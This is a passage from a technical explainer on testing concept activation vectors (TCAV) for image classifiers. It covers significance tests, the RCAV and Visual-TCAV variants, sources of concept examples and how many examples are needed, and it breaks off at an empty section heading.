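Since even two random sets of pictures yield a CAV, some scores are meaningless. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues keep the positive set and retrain the CAV against new random negative sets, typically 500 times. If the scores from *R* such runs have average $\bar{T}$ and standard deviation *s*, the statistic for a t-test against the neutral value is

$$t = \frac{\bar{T}-0.5}{s/\sqrt{R}}.$$

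A value far from zero in either direction would be unlikely if the true average were 0.5. Kim and colleagues halve the usual p-value threshold to correct for multiple tests and report only CAVs that pass. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, for example, dots scored high for zebras, but the CAVs for dots failed the test.

The number of runs strongly affects whether a score is statistically significant. Suppose the average score is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.1. With 10 runs, *t* is 0.6, far from significant. With 500 runs, *t* is 4.5, which is highly significant even though the score is still almost neutral. A user therefore has to look at the size of the score as well as its p-value.

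Later work usually replaces the fixed value of 0.5 with scores from CAVs that separate one random set from another. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs for each concept, all with the same positive set. They compare these CAVs' scores with the random CAVs' scores using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, and require a p-value below 0.01. *E-TCAV* (2026) also uses 30 CAVs but a threshold of 0.05, while Li recommends at least 10 random sets. Nicolson and colleagues note that the average random score is often close to 0.5. Swapping the two random sets reverses the CAV, which turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3.

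Li reproduces an example for zebras in the classifier Inception V3, using 10 random sets of 50 pictures. Stripes and zigzags pass the test, and dots fail. Zigzags may pass because the network responds to them separately from stripes or because a zigzag is a bent stripe, and the test cannot distinguish these explanations.

### What the test holds fixed

Every CAV for a concept in these tests uses the same positive set. Captum's tutorial *TCAV Image* shows the usual arrangement, pairing one set of striped pictures with one random set and then another. The spread of the scores therefore reflects the choice of negatives and any randomness in training the classifier, but not the error from an unrepresentative set of striped pictures.

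This error can be large enough to make a meaningless concept pass. Suppose the "positive" set is just another batch of random pictures, and the user computes each CAV as a difference of means. The CAV from run *j* is

$$\mathbf{v}_j = \bar{\mathbf{z}}_P - \bar{\mathbf{z}}_{N_j},$$

where only the second term changes. If the sets are equally large, half the variance of each CAV comes from the shared first term. In a layer with many dimensions, two such CAVs will typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, whereas unrelated directions would be nearly perpendicular. Over many runs, the random averages settle around the average of all pictures, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, and the CAVs settle around $\bar{\mathbf{z}}_P-\boldsymbol{\mu}$. This leftover vector reflects only the chance peculiarities of one batch, but it has a TCAV score of its own, which need not be 0.5. If the runs average 0.6, a t-test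 with enough of them will find a significant difference from 0.5.

If most of the user's striped pictures show animals on grass, every retrained CAV will partly represent grass, and the scores may be very consistent because of it. A significant result shows that the score stays consistent when the negative examples change, but someone who collected different striped pictures might get a different result.

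A user with a large enough pool can redraw the positives too. The melanoma study did this with skin pictures in which experts had marked a concept as present. From the 142 to 448 pictures it had per concept, it drew a new positive set of 60 for each of 20 runs, along with a new random set. *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?* (Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues, 2026), a study of heart recordings, drew up to 300 new positives and 300 new comparison examples in each of 200 trials. Someone with 30 pictures from a search engine cannot do this, but could train CAVs on different halves of the collection. Redrawing does not remove any bias in the pool as a whole.

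The method also explains one fixed network, and its results can change when that network is retrained. Jennah and colleagues trained five networks to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. They tested three concepts, such as irregular timing between heartbeats, at three depths. Only two of the nine results were significant with the same sign in all five networks. Four were significant with opposite signs in different networks. In the other three, the significant results all had the same sign, but at least one network showed no significant effect. In an early layer, closeness to a change of rhythm had a positive influence in two networks and a negative one in three.

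Jennah and colleagues counted a reversal if a single copy disagreed significantly with the first network, but requiring two copies to disagree would have given the same four reversals. Separately trained networks can use a concept differently, so these reversals need not be errors. However, they mean that a significant score for one network is weak evidence about another, even one with the same design and training data.

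### The original evidence

The caption experiment is the best evidence in the original paper, because it let Kim and colleagues check TCAV scores against an independent measure. They trained four networks to tell zebras, cabs and cucumbers apart, and varied how reliable the captions were in each network's training set. In one set every picture of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom, while in others some captions had a random word instead. They built one CAV from pictures of each class, and another from captions with all the other pixels shuffled. The independent measure of whether a network relied on the object was its accuracy on pictures without captions.

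All four networks recognised cabs well without captions, and in each of them the object had a higher TCAV score than the caption. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions had both higher accuracy without captions and a higher TCAV score for the object. These results support the method, but they cover only four networks and two reported classes, and Kim and colleagues judged the match by comparing charts. Accuracy without captions is also only an approximate measure, because it shows whether the object is enough for the network to classify a picture, not how much weight the network gives the object when a caption is also present.

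The 50-person study used two of these networks, the ones with the most and the least reliable captions. Each person did six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, they looked at four pictures with their maps, then rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. The maps led people to the right answer only 52% of the time, and the two kinds of map never both conveyed the right answer.

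That result counts against saliency maps, but it doesn't show that people do better with TCAV, because the original paper doesn't report giving anyone TCAV scores. Yeh and colleagues, who include Kim, later wrote in a review that people given TCAV scores were almost always right, but they gave no numbers.

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used classifiers. Using only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, they found that arms mattered more to the "dumbbell" class than the other concepts they tried. In earlier work, a picture generated to activate the network's dumbbell unit had also shown an arm holding the weight. Other results matched common sense, such as the importance of red to fire engines and stripes to zebras. Some pointed to bias, such as a high score for the concept "female" in the class "apron". Many of these scores came from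 relative CAVs, which separate one concept from related ones rather than from random pictures.

Most of these findings cannot be checked against an independent measure. The dumbbell result is the most convincing, because a different method had already suggested that the network associated dumbbells with arms. Agreement with common sense is weaker evidence, since the network may not work the way people expect.

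In the medical test, Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 4, signs that doctors associate with that grade had high TCAV scores, and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, a sign more typical of grade 2 also had a fairly high score. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and this score offers a plausible explanation. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less importance at grade 1. Kim and colleagues did not test the explanation by changing the network to see whether the errors would go away.

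### Taking a larger step

Concept sensitivity describes an infinitely small step, and the network may respond differently to a larger one. Suppose the zebra logit starts to rise only when the activation has moved two units along the CAV. The sensitivity is zero, yet a step of ten units would raise the logit. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, therefore proposed Robust CAV (RCAV), which takes a step of fixed length $\alpha$ and runs the rest of the network again:

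$$s_k(\mathbf{x}) = p_k(f(\mathbf{x})+\alpha\mathbf{v}) - p_k(f(\mathbf{x}))$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the network assigns to class *k*. Pfau and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10. To score a concept for a whole class, they take the share of pictures whose probability does not fall and subtract 0.5, so a neutral concept scores 0.

Using the probability instead of the logit can change the answer even for a small step. For example, a network with two classes might give a picture a zebra logit of 5 and a tiger logit of 4, which makes the probability of zebra 73%. If a step towards stripes raises the zebra logit by 1 and the tiger logit by 3, that probability falls to 27%. TCAV would count stripes as positive for zebra, whereas RCAV would count them as negative.

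Pfau and colleagues tested the method on pictures they could alter. They trained a network on images of lymph-node tissue after raising the contrast of all the cancerous samples, so that it could learn to use contrast. They then changed the contrast of each test picture by 3% and recorded how much the prediction shifted. A good measure should show which of any two pictures is more sensitive to contrast. In an early layer, RCAV ordered 92% of pairs correctly and TCAV 45%, slightly worse than guessing. On pictures of clothes with altered textures, RCAV ordered 64% correctly and TCAV 53%.

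The 45% comes from the layer where TCAV did worst. In the three later layers that Pfau and colleagues tested, TCAV ordered between 68% and 70% of pairs correctly, and RCAV between 83% and 91%. The larger step may not be the main reason for RCAV's advantage, much of which probably comes from measuring probability. When they increased the step from 0.1 to 1 and then to 10, the average change in probability also grew about tenfold each time, as it would if the network's response were linear. Even with a step of 0.1, RCAV ordered 81% of pairs correctly in the early layer.

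RCAV also tests significance differently. Pfau and colleagues shuffle the concept labels among the example pictures, train a CAV on the shuffled labels, and compute its score. They repeat this many times, and the p-value is the share of these null CAVs that score at least as far from neutral as the real one. More runs only make this p-value more precise, whereas in a t-test they can make even a small difference significant, because a t-test compares averages rather than individual CAVs.

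They compared the tests on pairs they expected to be unrelated: colours for the class "apron", and textures for "great white shark". TCAV with its t-test found a significant effect in 100% of cases. RCAV did so in 5% of cases for colours and 13% for textures, and in none after correction for multiple tests. For the sharks, they also tried each score with each test, without the correction:

| Test | RCAV score | TCAV score |
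|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

Both the score and the test contribute to the improvement, and the t-test performs badly with either score. But the percentages appear to come from only 15 cases (three textures at five layers), so 13% would be two cases. Some of the "false" positives could also be real, because nobody knows for certain that the network ignores texture in sharks.

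The shuffling test can also miss real effects. At a network's last layer, the ordinary TCAV score is 0 or 1 for every CAV, so all the null CAVs are as far from 0.5 as the real one. The p-value is then always 1, no matter how much the class depends on the concept.

### Explaining a single prediction

A TCAV score describes a class, but users often want to know why the network classified one picture as it did. Concept sensitivity can be calculated for a single picture, but it only measures how the prediction would change if the activation moved further towards the concept. A picture of a lion might have high sensitivity to stripes for the class "zebra" even though it contains no stripes. To explain a prediction, the user needs to know how much any stripes already in the picture contribute to it.

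Visual-TCAV, which De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Visual-TCAV*, estimates this contribution for convolutional networks and also shows where the concept appears. It proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the difference of means for the concept and average it over all positions, which leaves one weight $p_i$ for each unit *i*.
2. At each position in the new picture, multiply the units' values by these weights, add them up, and replace negative totals with zero. The result is a concept map.
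3. Rescale the map so that 0 corresponds to the typical level in the negative examples and 1 to the typical level in the positives.
4. Work out how much each unit at each position contributes to the class logit.
5. Add up the contributions, giving more weight to units with a high $p_i$ and to positions with a high value on the map.

Step 4 uses integrated gradients, an existing method that averages the gradient along a straight path from an all-zero activation to the actual one, then multiplies that average by the actual activation. This includes contributions that an ordinary gradient leaves out. Suppose the logit rises by one for each unit of stripes up to a level of 1, then stays flat, and the picture has a stripe level of 3. The gradient at 3 is zero, so the concept sensitivity is zero. Along the path from 0 to 3, the gradient averages 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives 1, the full amount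 that stripes added to the logit.

De Santis and colleagues keep only the positive contributions and scale them to add up to at most 1. For a picture of an ox that a network had labelled "dalmatian", they found that the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. Averaging such values over a few hundred pictures gives a score for the whole class that reflects the size of the contributions.

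De Santis and colleagues tested the method with a variation on the caption experiment. They trained five networks on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, and tagged 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the pictures with a coloured square containing the letter C, T or Z. They then tested the networks on pictures with the wrong tags. The more tagged pictures a network had been trained on, the lower its accuracy on this test. Accuracy fell fastest for cucumbers with a T, most of which the networks classified as taxis. The contributions that Visual-TCAV assigned to the cucumber and the T tag followed this pattern closely.

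The Z tag was a harder case. The network trained with tags on every picture labelled anything without a C or a T as a zebra, whether or not it had a Z. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the Z tag a contribution of almost zero.

TCAV gave sensible scores for the network trained without tags. For the other four, it gave high scores to both the objects and the tags, although their importance, judged by accuracy, varied greatly. This result is less favourable than the one Kim and colleagues got with captions. Looking only at the sign may be enough to detect that a network has linked a concept to a class, but the question here was whether objects or tags mattered more in networks that had learned to use both.

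Visual-TCAV drops negative contributions, so it cannot show that a concept counted against a class. Users also cannot add up the contributions of several concepts to see how much of a prediction they explain, because concepts such as "car" and "wheel" overlap and the method may count the same evidence under both.

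## Where do the example sets come from?

Users can get positive examples in several ways, which differ in how much effort they take, how precisely the user can specify the concept, and what errors they tend to introduce.

| Source | Cost to the user | Control over the concept | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated collection | Almost none | Only concepts on its list | Wrong labels, or company that the concept usually keeps |
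| Image search | Time to pick out pictures | Any concept with a name | Results reflect what people photograph and caption |
| The network's validation data | None if a program can measure the concept | Only what the data contain | The concept comes mostly from a few classes |
| Expert labels | Specialists' time | Precise, in the expert's own terms | Few examples |
| Knowledge graph | Choosing meanings from a menu | Meaning and breadth | Too few examples of narrow concepts |
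| Model linking text and images | Writing a description | Anything a phrase can describe | The model's own associations |
| Generated images | Computing time or fees | The wording of the prompt | Too little variety |

### Annotated collections

Broden merges several older datasets. It has 63,305 pictures, with labels for 584 objects but only 47 textures, according to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022). Its makers kept every label with at least 10 examples (*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, 2017), so some concepts have very few. When *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (2019) required 1,000 examples per concept, only about 200 labels were left.

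Most of the pictures also show several concepts at once. The same patch of pixels can count as "cat", "leg" and "black", so a positive set for "leg" may contain many cats. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, kept only pictures with a single labelled concept. That left 17,746 pictures for 468 concepts, an average of about 38 each.

Some labels are wrong. *Hide and Seek* (2026) lists Broden concepts with labels it describes as unreliable and shows random samples of their images. A user can run the same check in a few minutes by looking through a positive set before training a CAV on it.

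### One network, two collections

The choice of collection can change an explanation completely. Ramaswamy and colleagues studied a ResNet18 network that sorts pictures into the 365 scene classes of the Places365 dataset. They explained it once with ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and once with Pascal (10,103 pictures), both of which are parts of Broden.

One study approximated a network's predictions with weighted sums of labelled concepts, using concepts from either the ADE20k or the Pascal dataset. For the class "hockey arena", the concepts with the largest weights were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard in ADE20k, but plaything and road in Pascal. For "corn field", they were field, plant, sky and streetlight in ADE20k, while the Pascal list included tyre, dog and signboard.

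They then used logistic regression to train two CAVs for each of 32 shared concepts, one from ADE20k and one from Pascal. The two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08. The layer has 512 units, and two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so the two CAVs were only slightly more alike than unrelated directions. Yet given one picture with the concept and one without, the ADE20k CAVs ranked the picture with the concept higher 92% of the time on average, and the Pascal CAVs did so 88% of the time. For "rock", these figures were 93% and 83%, and the cosine was −0.02.

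Differences between the pictures explain some of this. Bedroom pictures in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while those in ADE20k show whole bedrooms. The estimator may also have contributed, since different scenery can change the direction of a classifier's vector for rocks even if rocks affect the network in the same way. Vectors computed as a difference of means might have agreed better across the two collections, but Ramaswamy and colleagues used only logistic regression.

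They also propose a way to measure how well a collection suits a network. They reset the network's final layer and retrained it on the collection to copy the original predictions. The retrained network can use all the original network's features, so an explanation restricted to labelled concepts should not do better. Its predictions matched the original ones 63.7% of the time with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20k. For a bird classifier and a collection of similar bird pictures, the figure was 89.3%. Size may explain part of the shortfall, since Pascal has only about 28 pictures for each of the 365 scenes.

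### Concepts that are harder than the classes

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "bathtub" suggests that the network recognises the fixtures and infers the room from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked whether networks recognise such concepts well enough for this to be plausible. They trained linear classifiers to detect each Broden concept from the activations of a ResNet18, and scored them by normalised average precision, which adjusts for how common each concept is. A classifier scores 100% if it ranks every picture with the concept above every picture without it.

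The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the Places365 classes. On the bird collection, the medians were 2.3% for concepts such as wing colour and 65.9% for species. Ramaswamy and colleagues then compared ten scene classes with the five concepts that an existing method weighted most heavily for each. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. For example, the scene "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its concepts "toilet" and "bathtub" scored 39.9% and 11.1%.

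They conclude that explanations should only use concepts that are easier to learn than the class. But the comparison is uneven, because the scene scores come from a whole network trained on scenes, while each concept got only a linear classifier on fixed activations, sometimes trained with little more than 10 positive examples. A network could also reach an accurate answer by combining inaccurate cues. If five independent cues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 84% of the time. So a low score is a good reason to distrust a CAV, but it doesn't prove that the network ignores the concept.

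### How many concepts people can use

Some explanations use hundreds of concepts, each with its own example set. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online to test whether people can make use of so many. Participants saw a picture and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and ticked the concepts they could see in the picture. The interface turned the ticks into scores for four classes, and the participants guessed which class the network had predicted. Another group saw ten example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

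| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Prediction correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the class that scored highest from a participant's ticks matched the network's prediction. Guessing would give 25%. The groups had only 25 to 50 members each, and their results varied widely, so concepts may have done better than example pictures by chance.

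When asked to trade off simplicity and correctness, 82% of participants chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend using no more than 32. They base that limit mainly on what participants preferred, since participants had already become worse at recognizing concepts well before 32. The study also tested only weighted sums, which require people to consider all the concepts together. A TCAV user can read one score at a time, but still has little reason to collect hundreds of example sets.

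### Matching the training data, and when not to

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise users to choose a collection of examples that resembles the data the network was trained on. They admit this advice is hard to follow because few collections have concept labels. They also warn that labelling the original training pictures could lead to overfitting.

A user has good reason to ignore the advice when two things the test is meant to distinguish almost always appear together in the training data. Suppose nearly everything striped in the training data is a zebra. A positive set drawn from those data would consist of zebras, and its CAV would score highly for the class "zebra" whether or not stripes mattered. To separate stripes from zebras, the user needs images of striped shirts and wallpaper, even if the training data contain few of them. A user also has reason to ignore the advice when the network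 will be used in a new setting. Someone who plans to use a network in a new hospital, for example, wants to know how it responds to that hospital's scans.

If the example pictures differ from the training data, the network may respond to them in ways that have little to do with its ordinary predictions. The user can limit this problem by using unfamiliar pictures only in the example sets and computing concept sensitivity on ordinary pictures of the class. It also helps to build a second CAV from familiar pictures and check whether the two CAVs give similar TCAV scores.

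The closest match to the training data is usually the validation data, which come from the same source but were not used in training. Pfau and colleagues suggest defining "red" by the 100 validation pictures with the most intense red. This takes no extra work, but it is limited to concepts that a program can measure. The reddest pictures may also be mostly fire engines and strawberries. To prevent this, Pfau and colleagues require the sets for all concepts to have matching numbers of pictures from each class. If the red set has five fire engines, the blue set needs five as well, and the validation data may not contain that many blue ones.

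### Colour patches or coloured objects?

For their ImageNet networks, Pfau and colleagues instead defined colours using patches of plain colour with random noise added. Images of red objects resemble the training data, but the objects' shapes and backgrounds may influence the CAV. The patches avoid this because they show only the colour, but they look like nothing in the training data.

Their rule for choosing between such sets uses the null CAVs from their significance test, which come from shuffling the concept labels among the example pictures. The user computes the null scores for each candidate set and picks the set whose scores vary least, which reduces the risk of missing a concept that matters. Suppose that 95% of the null scores lie within 0.3 of neutral for the objects, but within 0.1 for the patches. A real effect of 0.2 would then be significant with the patches but not with the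 objects.

Shuffling the labels erases the information about which pictures were positive, so the spread of the null scores depends only on the whole pool of pictures and the sizes of the sets. Swapping the labels of equally large red and blue sets would leave the spread unchanged, so it does not show which set captures "red" better. The rule is useful for choosing between sets that the user already has reason to trust.

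### Search engines and experts

An image search can supply examples of concepts that no collection has labelled. Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used 100 hand-picked pictures for each of eight concepts, including "leopard print", "fin" and "sphere". Choosing by hand takes time, but it lets the userреject pictures of animals from a set meant to show stripes, or look for more varied pictures. Otherwise, the set will contain whatever usually appears with the concept, such as suits in pictures of chief executives.

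Search engines are less useful for concepts that only specialists can recognise. In the melanoma study described earlier, experts had marked hundreds of pictures for some concepts, far more than most users could commission. Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024) note in *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval* that specialised examples are especially hard and costly to obtain when a concept is ambiguous, subjective or still changing. An expert's label is good evidence that an example contains the concept, but the labelled examples may also have other features in common.

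Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, computed CAVs for clinical concepts in an autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input, in this case chest X-rays. Training an autoencoder requires no diagnoses, but someone still has to identify which X-rays show each concept.

### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph is a database of things and the relations between them, such as "a cottage is a kind of house". Tětková and colleagues use three of them: WordNet, which language experts maintain, ConceptNet, which covers common-sense relations, and Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia. Their experiments use mainly WordNet and Wikidata. To collect examples of "house", a user would:

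1. enter the word and choose a meaning from a list that also offers a television drama, a style of dance music and the US House of Representatives;
2. look at some examples and, if they are too narrow or too broad, move up to "building" or down to "cottage" or "tree house";
3. add sub-concepts if wanted, checking the meaning of each;
4. let a program retrieve the data.

For images, the program searches Wikimedia Commons, a free media archive, for every picture tagged as depicting the chosen Wikidata item or anything listed under it. For text, it splits the concept's Wikipedia article into sentences and keeps those of 50 to 500 characters. If too few remain, it adds sentences from articles on sub-concepts. The negative sets contain random pictures from unrelated classes for images, and sentences from more than 25,000 random articles for text.

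Broad concepts yield far more material than narrow ones:

| Concept | Images | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | 22,558 | 609,456 |
| Cycling | 450 | 8,688 |
| Fruit | 1,818 | 2,266 |
| Apple | 1,431 | 313 |
| Berry | 192 | 119 |
| Tow truck | 128 | 55 |

These sets are larger than many annotated ones. Tětková and colleagues compared Wikimedia with the labelled collection Pascal VOC on five concepts. Wikimedia had between two and 29 times as many pictures of each, including 31,158 of cats compared with 1,080 in Pascal VOC. But the tags give little indication of how prominent the concept is, and a sentence from the article on apples may not mention an apple.

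Tětková and colleagues tested the sets on two image models, data2vec and ViT, and two language models, RoBERTa and BERT. They usually trained CAVs and the curved concept activation regions (CARs) on 200 positive and 200 negative examples. In data2vec's later layers, accuracy on new Wikimedia pictures was between 80% and 90%. Accuracy was lower in early layers, and unstable for some concepts with only 30 or 50 examples. CAVs and CARs agreed on more than 80% of inputs in later layers, so the curved boundary made little difference for these concepts.

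For four of the five concepts, classifiers trained on Wikimedia pictures were more accurate than those trained on Pascal VOC. Tětková and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the Wikimedia pictures. But they used cross-validation, which tests each classifier on pictures from its own source, so the Wikimedia pictures may just have been easier to classify.

In the more demanding test, Tětková and colleagues applied the Wikimedia classifiers to Pascal VOC. In data2vec's later layers, the classifiers were right 65% to 85% of the time before the model was fine-tuned to classify ImageNet pictures, and 73% to 97% afterwards. The directions were less consistent. CAVs for the same concept from the two sources had cosine similarities of 0.15 to 0.35 before fine-tuning and 0.2 to 0.5 after. When the researchers kept the source and redrew only the random negatives, the average similarity was between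 0.59 and 0.86, depending on the model and concept. Changing the source of the pictures therefore changed the CAV's direction much more than redrawing the negatives did, and a significance test that only redraws the negatives would not reveal this.

They also checked whether CAVs reflect the structure of the graph. They repeatedly took two sub-concepts of one main concept, such as apple and orange, and one of another, such as football, and found which two CAVs were most alike. Related pairs of fruits or motor vehicles were closest about 90% of the time, and related sports about 60%, compared with about 10% for unrelated pairs. The figure for sports may be lower because the category is broader and has more branches. This suggests that the models group these concepts much as people do, but the CAVs may partly reflect settings that fruits share, such as trees and bowls.

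### From a description to a CAV

A model such as CLIP, which places texts and images in a common space, can find pictures that match a written description. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026), a study of human brain scans, used CLIP to rank a pool that included 120,000 photographs by their similarity to a concept's name. Many of the top pictures did not clearly show the concept, especially if it was complex or the scene was crowded. Someone who collects examples this way still has to check them.

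Another approach needs no example pictures of the concept. *Text2Concept* (Moayeri et al., 2023) uses existing unlabelled pictures to fit a linear map between CLIP's space and the activation space of the network under study. The map then converts CLIP's vector for a phrase such as "striped fabric" into a vector in the network's activation space, which serves as a CAV. The same map has to work for every concept.

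LG-CAV, the method of Huang and colleagues, fits each CAV separately. It takes a pool *R* of 1,000 pictures, half of them the best matches for the description according to CLIP and half the worst. It then looks for a vector **v** whose cosine similarity with each picture's activation is as close as possible to CLIP's score $a(\mathbf{x})$ for that picture:

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}}\; \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in R}\bigl(\cos(\mathbf{v}, f(\mathbf{x})) - a(\mathbf{x})\bigr)^2$$

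A picture with faint stripes can have an intermediate score here, whereas an ordinary CAV treats every example as either positive or negative. If the user has some labelled examples, the method adds the usual classification error to this sum.

In this plain form, the method did worse than an ordinary CAV. With 10 positive and 10 negative examples per Broden concept, ordinary CAVs for ResNet18 classified new pictures with 68.9% accuracy, and plain LG-CAVs with 67.2%. The trouble is that cosine similarities in CLIP and in the other network have different averages and spreads, so no vector can reproduce CLIP's scores exactly as they stand. Huang and colleagues therefore rescale them:

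$$\tilde a(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{a(\mathbf{x})-\mu_{\text{CLIP}}}{\sigma_{\text{CLIP}}}\,\sigma_{\text{net}} + \mu_{\text{net}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the similarities in each model. A picture two standard deviations above CLIP's average now has a target two standard deviations above the network's average. This rescaling raised accuracy to 74.9%. Averaging over several wordings of the description raised it to 76.4%, and then giving more weight to pictures with a consistent similarity to the real positives raised it to 77.5%. The paper's version of the linear-map approach reached 70.0%. In the other networks, the full method typically beat ordinary CAVs by three to seven percentage points.

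Huang and colleagues also report that the new CAVs fit the classes better. They used a language model to find pairs of concepts and classes with similar names, which should be related. For these pairs in ResNet18, the average cosine between the CAV and the gradient of the class logit rose from 0.06 to 0.25, and the average TCAV score rose from 76% to 96%. Higher values need not mean more accurate explanations. If CLIP's best matches for "stripes" are mostly zebras, the CAV will also pick up other features of zebras, and this alone will raise its sensitivity for the class "zebra".

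When the user has no labelled pictures, the evidence is weaker. Huang and colleagues trained CAVs from descriptions of 40 ImageNet classes and used CLIP to find the 50 test pictures that best matched each one. Between 73% and 86% of these were among the 100 pictures that the CAV ranked highest, compared with about 5% for a random vector. The CAVs had clearly learned from CLIP, but the test's answers also came from CLIP, so the test cannot detect CLIP's mistakes.

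### Generated pictures

A text-to-image model can generate pictures of a concept from a prompt. In *Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models*, Campi, De Santis and colleagues (2025) generated examples this way, used a model that links text and images to discard faulty ones, and trained CAVs on the rest. They conclude that this works best for simple concepts such as textures.

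The results vary by concept. With the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, Campi and colleagues found a cosine similarity between CAVs from generated and real images of 0.87 for "honeycombed" and 0.89 for "cloister", but only 0.48 for "striped" and 0.32 for "pen". Fine-tuning the generator on a few real images raised the similarity to 0.92 for "striped" and 0.93 for "pen". For "sphere" it rose only from 0.40 to 0.48, and for "steeple" it fell from 0.85 to 0.75.

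Astolfi and colleagues tested newer image generators without fine-tuning. For each of 41 concepts, they made 200 pictures with each of three models, using one fixed prompt for textures and another for objects. Two of the models ran on an ordinary graphics card and took 5 to 10 minutes per concept. The third, GPT-Image-1, cost about $150, including some edited pictures for a later test. The average cosine similarity between CAVs from generated pictures and CAVs from real ones was between 0.54 and 0.59.

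That figure is not comparable to the 0.08 between ADE20k and Pascal, because Astolfi and colleagues computed both of their CAVs as differences of means with the same negative set. Anything that separates both positive sets from those negatives, such as a close-up view, raises the similarity, even if it has nothing to do with the concept.

The generated pictures also changed the explanations. Astolfi and colleagues used Visual-TCAV to measure each concept's contribution on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing real examples with generated ones shifted the contribution by about 0.04 on average. They then had an image editor remove the concept from the class pictures, for example the grass around a golf ball. The contribution fell by 0.031 on average with CAVs from real pictures, but by only 0.013 to 0.016 with CAVs from generated pictures. If the editing worked, the CAVs from generated pictures responded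 less to the concept's presence.

Lack of variety is a likely reason. Astolfi and colleagues split each concept's pictures into two separate groups and compared the CAVs from each. At every group size, the CAVs from generated pictures agreed more closely than those from real ones. A user who checks a CAV by retraining it on different halves of the example set could easily mistake this agreement for reliability, when the generator is only producing similar pictures. Prompts for striped fish, striped awnings and striped socks would make the set more varied and the check more informative.

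## How many examples are enough?

A user has to choose how many positives to collect, how many negatives to use in each run, and how many runs to do with fresh negatives. Positives take the most work, because someone has to find or label them. Random negatives take almost no work to collect, and another run takes only computing time. The three numbers also control different errors. Using more negatives makes a CAV depend less on which random pictures it happened to get, and averaging over more runs reduces the variation that remains. If the 30 striped pictures are a poor sample of striped things, adding negatives or runs doesn't help.

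### Accuracy levels off early

Schmalwasser and colleagues increased the size of equally sized positive and negative sets and measured CAV accuracy near the end of three image networks. Accuracy stayed high in all three once each set had more than 60 pictures, so they recommend at least 60 examples per concept. They then kept each set at 60 pictures and varied the number of random sets. Average accuracy barely changed, but it fluctuated less with more random sets, and they used 100 random sets in their last experiment.

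*Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (2025) used fewer, with a minimum of 20 examples per concept. A higher minimum would have left fewer concepts to analyze, since 82 had at least 10 examples, 63 had at least 20, and 43 had at least 50. This minimum was chosen after the average importance score showed no trend, at 0.098 with 10 examples per concept, 0.084 with 20 and 0.115 with 50. But the scores of individual concepts could still have changed with the number of examples.

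Accuracy is also a weak test, because many different directions can separate the same two sets. Schmalwasser and colleagues computed 30 CAVs per concept in their main comparison, each from 60 positives and 60 negatives, changing only the negatives. The average cosine similarity between two of these CAVs ranged across models from 0.60 to 0.83 for FastCAV and from 0.22 to 0.45 for the SVM.

Even FastCAV's figures are flattering, because the CAVs share their positives and therefore any error in the positive average. Let $D$ be the squared length of the true difference between the two means, and let $E_P$ and $E_N$ be the expected squared errors in the two estimated averages. In a layer with many dimensions, two differences of means with the same positives and different negatives have a cosine of roughly

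$$c = \frac{D+E_P}{D+E_P+E_N}.$$

If the user redraws the positives as well, $E_P$ disappears from the numerator. When both sets are equally large and varied, the cosine drops from $c$ to $2c-1$, so FastCAV's 0.83 becomes 0.66 and its 0.60 becomes 0.20. Striped pictures are usually more alike than random ones, which makes both $E_P$ and the drop smaller.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many pictures a stable direction needs. FastCAV's average for ResNet50 was 0.82, which corresponds to 0.63 with both sets redrawn. Raising the 0.63 to 0.9 would take roughly 300 pictures in each set. Sixty may be enough for a CAV to recognise stripes but still leave its direction quite uncertain.

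### How much scores vary between runs

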